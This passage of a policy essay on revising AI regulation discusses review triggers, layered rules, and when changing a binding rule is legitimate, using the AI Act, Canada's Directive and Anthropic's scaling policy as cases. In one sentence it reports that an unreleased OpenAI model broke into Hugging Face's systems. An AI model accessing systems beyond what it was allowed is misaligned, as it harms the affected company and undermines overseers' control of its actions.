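3. Policy officials decide whether to recommend a new standard.

The agency has often missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits. But it has completed reviews for all six pollutants in the programme and changed many of the standards, tightening some and relaxing others. The standard for airborne particles changed most. It originally covered all suspended particles, but after studies linked small particles more closely to illness, the agency limited those under 10 micrometres and later those under 2.5. Congress also funded ten years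 of research for the coming reviews of this standard.

McCray and colleagues argue that a planned review encourages research, because people have little reason to study a rule that everyone treats as final. They also found that all five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule. By contrast, Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat and the European Commission each assess their own AI rules and draft the changes, and officials who wrote a rule may be slow to conclude that it has failed.

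This research shows that planned adaptation is possible, even for rules with very high stakes, but it does not show that planned adaptation produces better rules. McCray and colleagues searched informally, covered only the United States and had no comparison group. More than a decade later, The Regulatory Review's *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021) still found little research on how often agencies use periodic review or how well it works.

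Planned adaptation is also unpopular with established firms and regulators. At a conference summarized in IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), Oye said that established firms prefer the rules they have already adapted to and worry that reviews will only make the rules stricter. Regulators worry that frequent changes will look arbitrary. In the cases McCray and colleagues describe, pressure for planned adaptation came from outside the agency, often from Congress.

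IRGC, an organization that studies risk governance, replies that some instability is unavoidable when technology keeps changing. It argues that planned reviews are easier to prepare for than the abrupt overhaul of a rule left unchanged until a crisis. This is plausible, but the report does not measure whether firms find it easier to invest under planned review.

### Dates, events and measurements

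A review can start on a set date, after an event such as a serious incident, or when a measurement passes a set level.

| Trigger | Who measures | How it can fail | What people can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Nobody has to | Officials start late, or a problem arises just after a review | When the next review is due |
| Event | Companies, users or independent investigators | Nobody notices or reports the event, or a company plays it down | What will start a review, if the rule lists the events, but not when |
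| Capability or computing power | Usually the developer | The developer chooses a favourable test or stays just below the level, or the measure stops tracking the danger | Computing power before training; capability often only after testing |

A date is the simplest trigger, and a missed date is easy to prove, which helps outsiders put pressure on a slow agency, as they did with the lawsuits over air quality. But the date has to suit the duties under review. In 2012 the US government set fuel economy targets for cars up to 2025 and planned a review for 2017. Oil prices then fell far below what officials had assumed, which cast doubt on the original case for the targets. The review was due several years before the targets for 2022 to 2025 applied, so officials could reconsider them while carmakers still had time to adjust. The AI Act's reviews are due in August 2028, which is too late for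 officials to change the high-risk duties for AI in products before companies must comply, and too early for them to learn from experience with those duties.

An event trigger removes the wait for the next scheduled review. If reviews start every 24 months and changing a rule takes 18 months from the start of a review, a problem that appears at a random time will lead to a new rule after 30 months on average. Starting a review immediately cuts this to 18 months.

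Event triggers work only if someone detects the event. US aviation does this well. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident, and it also studies near misses. The board was part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the aviation regulator, until Congress made it independent in 1975. By then, cargo doors had failed in flight on some DC-10 aircraft, and critics had accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations. According to figures McCray and colleagues cite, the board has issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have carried out over 80 percent of them.

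Drug safety shows how the same approach can fail. The US relied on doctors to report harmful reactions to new medicines. A busy doctor had to suspect that the drug had caused the problem, doubt their own choice of treatment and then file a report. The system's weaknesses became a public issue after the painkiller Vioxx's serious side effects made headlines.

Reviewing a rule only when incidents are reported will probably work better for spectacular failures than for common, hidden ones. When an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, there was a clear event to investigate. Biased decisions are harder to notice. A person refused a benefit may not know that software influenced the decision, and the officer may see nothing unusual in a single refusal. To find such bias, officials need to look at results across many cases, which they can do on a schedule.

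Kolt and colleagues, who favour early intervention, argue that when a risk can spread quickly through connected systems, the harm from delay may multiply while the cost of an early safeguard grows more slowly. They suggest that policymakers may sometimes need to amend safety standards based on interim test results. But interim results can be wrong, and companies would then have prepared for a change that officials later reversed. This is a good reason to require less evidence for starting a review than for changing the rule. An unnecessary review wastes officials' time, but an unnecessary change also wastes the money of everyone who complied.

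### Can a number decide when to act?

Someone has to choose the measure for a measured trigger, even though such a trigger may seem more objective. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. If a law called for a review when a model reached 80 percent, Astra would trigger it only on the adapted setup. Once models reach 100 percent, the test can't detect further progress.

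Computing power is easier to measure, but a review trigger based on it can fail to catch important changes. Xavier notes that developers have made large gains by refining models after training and by letting them compute for longer when they answer. A threshold for training computation, such as the one in the AI Act, may therefore fail to catch a model that becomes dangerous through these methods. A developer could also stay just below the threshold and rely on them.

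Weaver (1989), in *Setting and Firing Policy Triggers*, studied government policies that change automatically when a statistic changes. He argued that governments adopt them partly to avoid blame and to bind future policymakers. In his view, they often politicize the statistics and make policy harmfully rigid. A company whose duties depend on a test score would likewise have a reason to dispute the test.

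These problems are less serious if the number only starts a review, because officials can still decide that it was misleading. But an automatic change is much faster. Xavier recommends "if-then" triggers that would, for example, restrict access to a system or suspend it as soon as certain capabilities or patterns of incidents appear. Officials would do the consultation and drafting beforehand, so the delay *L* could fall almost to zero once the trigger was met. However, they would have to choose a response before knowing exactly what had gone wrong. Automatic triggers therefore suit temporary measures that officials can easily reverse, such as extra human checks, better than permanent changes to the law.

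*Adaptive Regulation* (Schrepel, 2026) compared eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024 and found that nearly all of them schedule reviews, typically every three to five years. Only the AI Act and the Chips Act, which supports Europe's semiconductor industry, define indicators to guide those reviews. The AI Act's indicators include the resources of national authorities, the penalties they impose and the state of technical standards.

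Schrepel regards these indicators as clear, but they tell the Commission only what to examine, not what result should lead to a change.

Schrepel also found that only the Commission can formally start a revision under any of the eight laws, although the AI Act lets a board of national representatives recommend changes. He proposes letting several bodies, including member states, trigger a review, so that one can still happen if one institution neglects it. Nobody has tested this for AI rules. Sharing the power would make gaps harder to ignore, but it could also leave officials constantly reviewing the rules, as happened in Canada. Schrepel warns against fixing outdated rules by changing them constantly.

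### Should a rule state when it stops being valid?

Aviation offers a model for combining review dates with events that trigger a review. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes how the industry approves the software tools that engineers use to develop and check aircraft software. An applicant must show that a tool is fit for its purpose before relying on it, and the approval covers only the conditions in which the applicant obtained it.

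| What has changed | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing; the approval still holds |
| Only the environment in which the tool runs | Show that the new environment is equivalent |
| The tool itself | Analyze the effects and repeat the affected parts of the approval |

Zietsman proposes a similar approach for documents governing AI systems. Each would list the events that end its validity, set a date for checking it even if none of them occurs, and specify who must start the check. He also suggests listing the assumptions behind the document, because these can fail without any single event. His example is a drone collision-avoidance system whose safety argument assumes perfect sensors and cooperative aircraft nearby. If the sensors turn out to be imperfect, the argument no longer holds, even if the software has not changed.

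The aviation procedure is established practice, but its use for AI governance documents is only a proposal. Zietsman examined 34 such documents and found that none stated when it would stop being valid. They were mostly standing instructions for AI models and coding agents, so the result is weak evidence about laws, many of which do have review clauses. Zietsman designed the scoring method himself and used AI models to do the scoring.

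A more basic limit of the comparison is that companies no longer have to follow a safety duty once it lapses, as with a sunset clause, whereas engineers stop relying on a tool that loses its approval until someone checks it again, which is the safe outcome. The aviation approach therefore fits permissions, exemptions and a company's own argument that its model is safe better than it fits safety duties.

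A binding rule could still state its assumptions, as long as a failed assumption triggered a review instead of ending the duty. The AI Act's computing threshold, for example, assumes that models trained with less computation are usually less capable. Under this approach, if several models below the threshold matched the most advanced ones above it, the Commission would have to review the figure, but the threshold would stay in force during the review. Companies would know in advance what kind of evidence could change their duties.

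### Stable duties, changeable details

Frequent reviews help most when changes are quick, so lawmakers can put lasting duties in the law and leave the details that go out of date fastest to documents that officials can change more easily. Schrepel recommends that each law state explicitly which parts belong where. The EU and Canada already divide their rules in roughly this way.

| Part of the rules | Who can change it |
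|---|---|
| AI Act: bans, high-risk areas and maximum fines | Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission |
| AI Act: list of high-risk uses and computing threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| AI Act: guidelines on what the list covers | The Commission |
| Canada: text of the Directive | The Treasury Board |
| Canada: questions and weights in the impact assessment | The Chief Information Officer |

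Layers can give companies some certainty about the general duty while its details change, though how much depends on how specific the duty is. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles, such as a duty to make advanced AI safe, with specific rules, such as a duty to run a particular test. Specific rules are easier to plan for and enforce, but they go out of date sooner and can encourage companies to meet the wording of a rule without serving its purpose. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles under close supervision and adding more specific rules as regulators learn what works.

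They assume the developers of the most advanced models can cope with uncertainty. That is reasonable for a company with a large legal department, but less so for a small firm selling hiring software, which may not know what a broad principle requires. They also assume regulators have limited expertise at first, so they call for officials to build it urgently. Without that expertise, a company could largely decide for itself what the principle means.

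Layering does not help if the stable part has become outdated. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted systems by their intended purpose. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, showed that one model could serve many purposes with very different risks, and lawmakers added a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Schrepel argues that they could do this only because they had not yet adopted the Act. That may be too strong, since the Digital Omnibus later amended the Act quickly, but it did not have to redesign the Act's basic structure.

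A detail that is easy to change may still go unchanged. Regulators once required extra metal in cast aircraft parts to allow for uncertainty about the casting process. According to a presentation summarized by IRGC, engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement remains. The Commission has also not used any of its powers to adopt delegated acts under the AI Act. A detail in a lower layer therefore needs its own review date or trigger.

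The main weakness of layering is that it can move important choices to less accountable bodies. Raising a computing threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations would free some developers from safety duties and leave the public with less protection, even though the change looks technical. The weights in Canada's questionnaire can determine whether a human must make the final decision on someone's benefits. In the EU, companies will follow specifications from unelected standards bodies.

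Officials and technical experts may make these choices better than legislators and can correct mistakes sooner. But a change in a lower layer usually gets less public attention, and the people it affects may have no vote or veto over it. If lawmakers assign a decision to a lower layer only because it involves a number, they can delegate a political choice without noticing.

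## When is a change to a binding rule legitimate?

Companies that planned around a binding rule want it to last, while people it harmed or failed to protect want a better one. A legitimate revision gives both groups some reason to accept the decision, even if one of them dislikes the result. A rule-maker can change a rule quickly and lawfully without giving them that reason.

### Why rules should stay constant

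In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller described a fictional king, Rex, who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. For example, Rex keeps his rules secret, demands the impossible, and changes the rules so often that "the subject cannot orient his action by them", in the words of a blog summary, *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008). Fuller concluded that laws should be general, public, clear, consistent, possible to obey and fairly constant. They should apply only to future conduct, and officials should enforce them as written.

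*Declaring Law* (Harmon, 2025) explains that Fuller saw law as a reciprocal relationship. A government expects people to live by its rules, so it owes them rules they can follow. Fuller thought that a lawmaker who broke the principles for making such rules insulted people's dignity as responsible agents. The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart replied that these principles were only rules of efficiency, which instructions for poisoning someone could satisfy just as well.

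This dispute affects what a lawmaker owes people when a rule changes. If constancy matters only for efficiency, a change is justified whenever the new rule's benefits outweigh the disruption. If Fuller was right, the lawmaker also owes an explanation to the people whose plans the change upset, however good the new rule is.

James Madison made a related argument in a 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution (excerpted in the Bill of Rights Institute's *Handout A*). He argued that electing lawmakers does people little good if the laws "undergo such incessant changes" that nobody can guess what they will be tomorrow. He also thought unstable laws favoured shrewd and wealthy people, who could follow each change and profit from it. In AI, a large developer's legal department gives it a similar advantage over a small firm.

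A rule can be amended often without upsetting people's plans. Anthropic's changes to version 3.0 of its scaling policy mostly affected its own staff, whereas the AI Act's only amendment disrupted companies in many industries.

How much stability people can expect from a rule also depends on who has to follow it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), Fuller accepted that general laws do not suit every task of government and that some tasks need "managerial direction". Canada's Directive is partly managerial direction, because the government uses it to instruct its own departments. A department therefore has a weaker claim to stability than a private company does. But the Directive also affects people outside government, because it determines whether someone refused a benefit gets an explanation.

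### What protection does EU law give?

Two principles of EU law serve a similar purpose to Fuller's. Legal certainty requires rules to be clear, precise and predictable in their effects. The protection of legitimate expectations, which follows from legal certainty, helps people who reasonably relied on the existing law.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Berlington Hungary and Others* (2015) shows how far this protection goes. Hungary had allowed amusement arcades to run slot machines. In 2011 it raised the monthly tax fivefold, to 500,000 forints per machine, and added a second tax on revenue. The operators said an average machine earned only 200,000 forints a month. Hungary also required them to connect their machines to a central server from January 2013, and they spent money preparing. But in 2012 it banned slot machines outside casinos. The arcades' licences ended the day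 after the law took effect, with no transition period or compensation.

The Court held that a business cannot count on the law staying the same and can only challenge how the legislature changes it. But a legislature that revokes business licences must give their holders enough time to adapt or reasonable compensation. The Court also said that a business can suffer considerably if it makes costly investments to comply with a scheme that the legislature then suddenly withdraws before the announced date. The Court left the Hungarian court to decide whether Hungary had broken these principles.

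A manufacturer that prepared its machinery for the AI Act's high-risk duties could make a similar complaint, because the Digital Omnibus removed machinery from the rules that apply directly. The complaint would probably fail because the Omnibus revoked no licence and left the company free to sell its products. The change was also neither sudden nor unforeseeable, because the Commission had proposed the Omnibus eight months before it became law.

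These principles give less help to the people a rule protects. A job applicant who expected the AI Act's safeguards from August 2026 has no licence to lose and has made no investment, so the applicant has less evidence of loss to show a court than the manufacturer does, even though the applicant may have lost more.

In a passage quoted by the blogger DBx (2021), Fuller argued that governments should also respect the justified expectations they create through their conduct where no announced rule applies. On this view, Colorado's attorney general should keep to an informal offer of lenient enforcement, even though it has no legal force.

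### Promises that become costly to keep

Even a government that wants the best for everyone has trouble keeping some promises. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with houses on a flood plain. Suppose it is best if nobody builds there, so the government promises never to pay for flood defences. If people believe the promise, they build elsewhere, and keeping it costs the government nothing. But once houses are there, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People can foresee this, so they build on the flood plain and the government then pays for the defences.

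Their two-period model shows what goes wrong. Social welfare *S* depends on people's decisions *x*₁ and *x*₂ and on government policies π₁ and π₂. People make decision *x*₁ before the government sets policy π₂, but they base it partly on the policy they expect. The functions *X*₁ and *X*₂ describe how their decisions respond. A government that waits until the second period treats *x*₁ as settled and chooses π₂ so that

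∂*S*/∂*x*₂ · ∂*X*₂/∂π₂ + ∂*S*/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan made in advance would add another term to the left-hand side:

∂*X*₁/∂π₂ · [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + ∂*S*/∂*x*₂ · ∂*X*₂/∂*x*₁].

This term measures how the expected policy affects welfare by changing people's earlier decisions. In the flood plain example, it represents the houses people would not build if they expected no dams. By the second period, people have already made those decisions, so the government ignores this effect.

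The start date of an AI duty can create the same problem. Suppose preparing costs companies €10 million in total and the safeguards are worth €30 million to the public. If the duty starts before companies are ready, they must withdraw products, and society loses €50 million. Postponing the duty costs the public €20 million in lost protection.

| Are companies ready? | What the rule-maker does | Result for society |
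|---|---|---|
| Yes | Keeps the date | €20 million gain |
| No | Keeps the date | €50 million loss |
| No | Postpones | €20 million loss |

Society is €20 million better off if companies believe the date will hold. But if they do not prepare, postponing the date does less damage than keeping it, and companies can foresee that it would be postponed. No single company can force a postponement, so each has to guess whether enough others will put off preparing.

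Kydland and Prescott stressed that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" for the problem to arise. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that it does not require a conflict of interests either, since it arises even in a society of identical households. AI companies and the public do have conflicting interests, which gives people further reason to doubt a promise.

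Kydland and Prescott proposed keeping rules simple, so that people notice when a policymaker departs from them, and making them slow to change except in emergencies. For example, Congress could pass rules on taxes and monetary policy that take effect only two years later. With the same delay for AI, the evidence behind a new rule would be at least two years old when the rule took effect. An exception for emergencies would help, but someone would have to decide what counts as an emergency.

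Their argument applies most clearly when the rule-maker has learned nothing new and finds an old promise inconvenient, and less clearly when it has discovered a mistake. Their framework also allows policies to depend on observable events, so a promise can include exceptions and still be credible if the rule-maker states them in advance.

It therefore matters whether the reason for a change is new. Anthropic had both old and new reasons for dropping its promise to pause. It had suspected from the start that it could not meet the later requirements alone, but had not expected its tests to be so inconclusive.

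### Why an outdated rule loses legitimacy too

Constancy is only one of Fuller's eight principles, and the others can require changing a rule. Canada's Directive was unclear while departments could not tell what it meant to "recommend" a decision. The EU's high-risk duties would have been hard to obey without technical standards. If officials quietly ignore an unworkable rule, they also break the principle that they should enforce the law as written. Leaving the text unchanged then doesn't make the rule predictable, because people have to guess which parts officials still enforce.

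A stable rule can also fail the people it is meant to protect. Carmakers could plan around the EU's flawed emissions test, while the public breathed more pollution than the limits seemed to allow.

EU law nevertheless supports stability more than updating. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) lists both precision and flexibility among the qualities that legal definitions need. It derives precision from legal certainty, a principle that can invalidate a law if lawmakers violate it, but flexibility only from good legislative practice. A company can therefore challenge a vague definition in court, while someone harmed by an outdated one usually has to persuade lawmakers to change it.

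### Who decides, how they decide and what results

Political scientists distinguish several reasons for accepting a decision. Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy, which comes from people having a say in a decision, from output legitimacy, which comes from the decision solving their problems. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on qualities of the process in between, such as openness, competence and accountability.

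A revision can be strong on one kind of legitimacy and weak on another. Parliament and the Council gave the Digital Omnibus strong input legitimacy, because voters elect Parliament and national governments make up the Council. Its throughput legitimacy was weaker because the Commission proposed it without an impact assessment. Its output legitimacy is still uncertain because nobody knows whether companies and authorities will use the extra time well.

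The public has little input into Anthropic's policy and cannot vote for the company's board or veto its decisions. The company could still claim output legitimacy if its new approach made AI safer. But outsiders cannot easily judge that claim, and the people exposed to the risk did not choose Anthropic to judge it for them.

Schmidt argued that giving people more say can sometimes make up for poorer results, and vice versa, but that a good process cannot make up for a lack of say or good results. A bad process can damage the legitimacy that comes from either. This matters for AI governance because companies and officials can publish detailed change logs without giving anyone else influence over the changes.

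### Six tests for a revision

These arguments suggest six questions to ask about a change to a binding rule.

1. Had the rule-maker fixed the procedure beforehand? If not, it could have picked one that suited the result it wanted.
2. Did it hear the people affected? They include those whom the rule protects as well as those who must follow it.
3. Did it publish its reasons and a redline? Readers can then check whether the explanation covers every change.
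4. Was the duty just about to take effect? This is when a promise is most tempting to break.
5. Does the rule-maker itself gain from the change? If so, its own judgment that the change is necessary is weaker evidence.
6. Can someone independent object, and can the objection stop the change?

The six questions leave out whether the new rule is good, because people often disagree about that and the evidence may take years to arrive. If the answer to the fourth or fifth is "yes", the change can still be legitimate, but the rule-maker should offer better reasons and face a stronger outside check.

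The table applies the tests to three actual revisions and to an invented delegated act that raises the AI Act's computing threshold.

| Test | Canada's 2023 amendments | Anthropic's version 3.0 | Digital Omnibus | Delegated act on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure fixed beforehand? | Partly; the review was compulsory, but consultation was not | Yes | Yes, but the Commission skipped the impact assessment | Yes |
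| Affected people heard? | Yes, in two rounds | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the public had no right to comment | Yes, though with little time | National experts; the wider public if the Commission chooses |
| Reasons and redline? | Reasons; no known redline | Detailed reasons; no redline | Reasons and the wording of each amendment | Reasons and the wording of the amendment |
| Duty about to take effect? | Not for departments, but the Secretariat was behind on its own reviews | Probably; a model was close to one threshold | Yes, six days later | Depends on the date |
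| Rule-maker gains? | A little, from fewer reviews | Yes, from being free to continue | Partly; it relieves institutions that caused some of the delay | A little, from having fewer developers to supervise |
| Independent objection? | Outsiders could comment but not block | The trust could object but not block | Parliament or the Council could block the Commission's proposal | Parliament or the Council can block |

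Anthropic meets the test of having a fixed procedure about as well as the EU institutions do, but its own board had the final say, so that test does little to distinguish the cases. The last row distinguishes them better. In the EU, other institutions can stop the Commission, while Anthropic and the Canadian government only have to listen to outside views.

Canada's amendments look the least suspicious because they mainly added duties for the government's own departments. But they also relaxed a review requirement that the officials who drafted them had fallen behind on. Those officials published their reasons before the decision, which gave critics a chance to respond.

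Bad timing is sometimes innocent, because evidence that a duty is unworkable may emerge only as the deadline approaches. This happened with the missing standards that led to the Omnibus. Anthropic's decision to narrow its security standard eight days before a launch in May 2025 is harder to excuse, because its reasons for the change were not new.

The *Berlington* case offers a sensible way to judge a rule change that benefits the rule-maker. The operators said that Hungary's real aim was to raise tax revenue. The Court of Justice of the European Union replied that a benefit to the state's budget does not invalidate a restriction if the state mainly and consistently pursues a legitimate aim. It also required Hungary to supply the evidence. Anthropic's later pause in releasing advanced models is some evidence that it did not drop its earlier promise merely to keep selling. But no court or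 regulator required the company to prove that, and one decision nine months later is little evidence of whether it will be consistent.

### When a good procedure weakens protection

The fourth review of Canada's Directive probably ended departments' duty to release source code, a duty that had helped the public check automated decisions. The review's procedure was good, because anyone who wanted to keep the duty could see the proposed deletion and comment before the government decided.

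Such a change can be legitimate and still be a mistake. Hart's example of poisoning applies because a rule-maker can follow every formal principle and still adopt a harmful rule. Opponents then have reason to accept the new rule as binding while they campaign to reverse it. They would have less reason if the government had removed the duty without telling anyone, even if the new text were identical.

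A fair procedure cannot justify every change. Suppose the Commission raised the AI Act's computing threshold so far that hardly any model had to meet the safety duties. Even if it consulted everyone and waited six months for objections, it would be undoing a choice that Parliament and the Council had made. That would go beyond updating a non-essential element of the law, so the Commission should propose new legislation instead.

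### When a hasty procedure strengthens protection

Lawmakers added the ban on nudification apps to the Omnibus without an impact assessment and gave companies little time to comply. On procedure alone, the ban looks worse than Canada's removal of the source code duty.

Speed was easier to justify for the ban because people were already being harmed and companies could just switch off an image feature. The lawmakers who voted for the ban did not stand to profit from it the way a company can from loosening its own policy. Parliament and the Council also both had to agree, so the independent check remained despite the haste.

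A protective aim does not excuse every hasty change, though. Hungary said it was protecting people from gambling addiction when it closed the arcades' slot machines overnight, but the Court still held that operators needed time or compensation. Haste also makes mistakes more likely. If lawmakers ban too much and later have to narrow the ban, companies that obeyed will have spent money complying for nothing, and the next urgent ban will be less believable.

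Companies that tighten their own policies are a simpler case, because they bear most of the burden themselves. When OpenAI imposed stricter security on its work on Astra in August 2026, it had little need to consult the public first. Outsiders have more reason to object if a company later removes such a safeguard just as quickly, because they may have come to rely on it.
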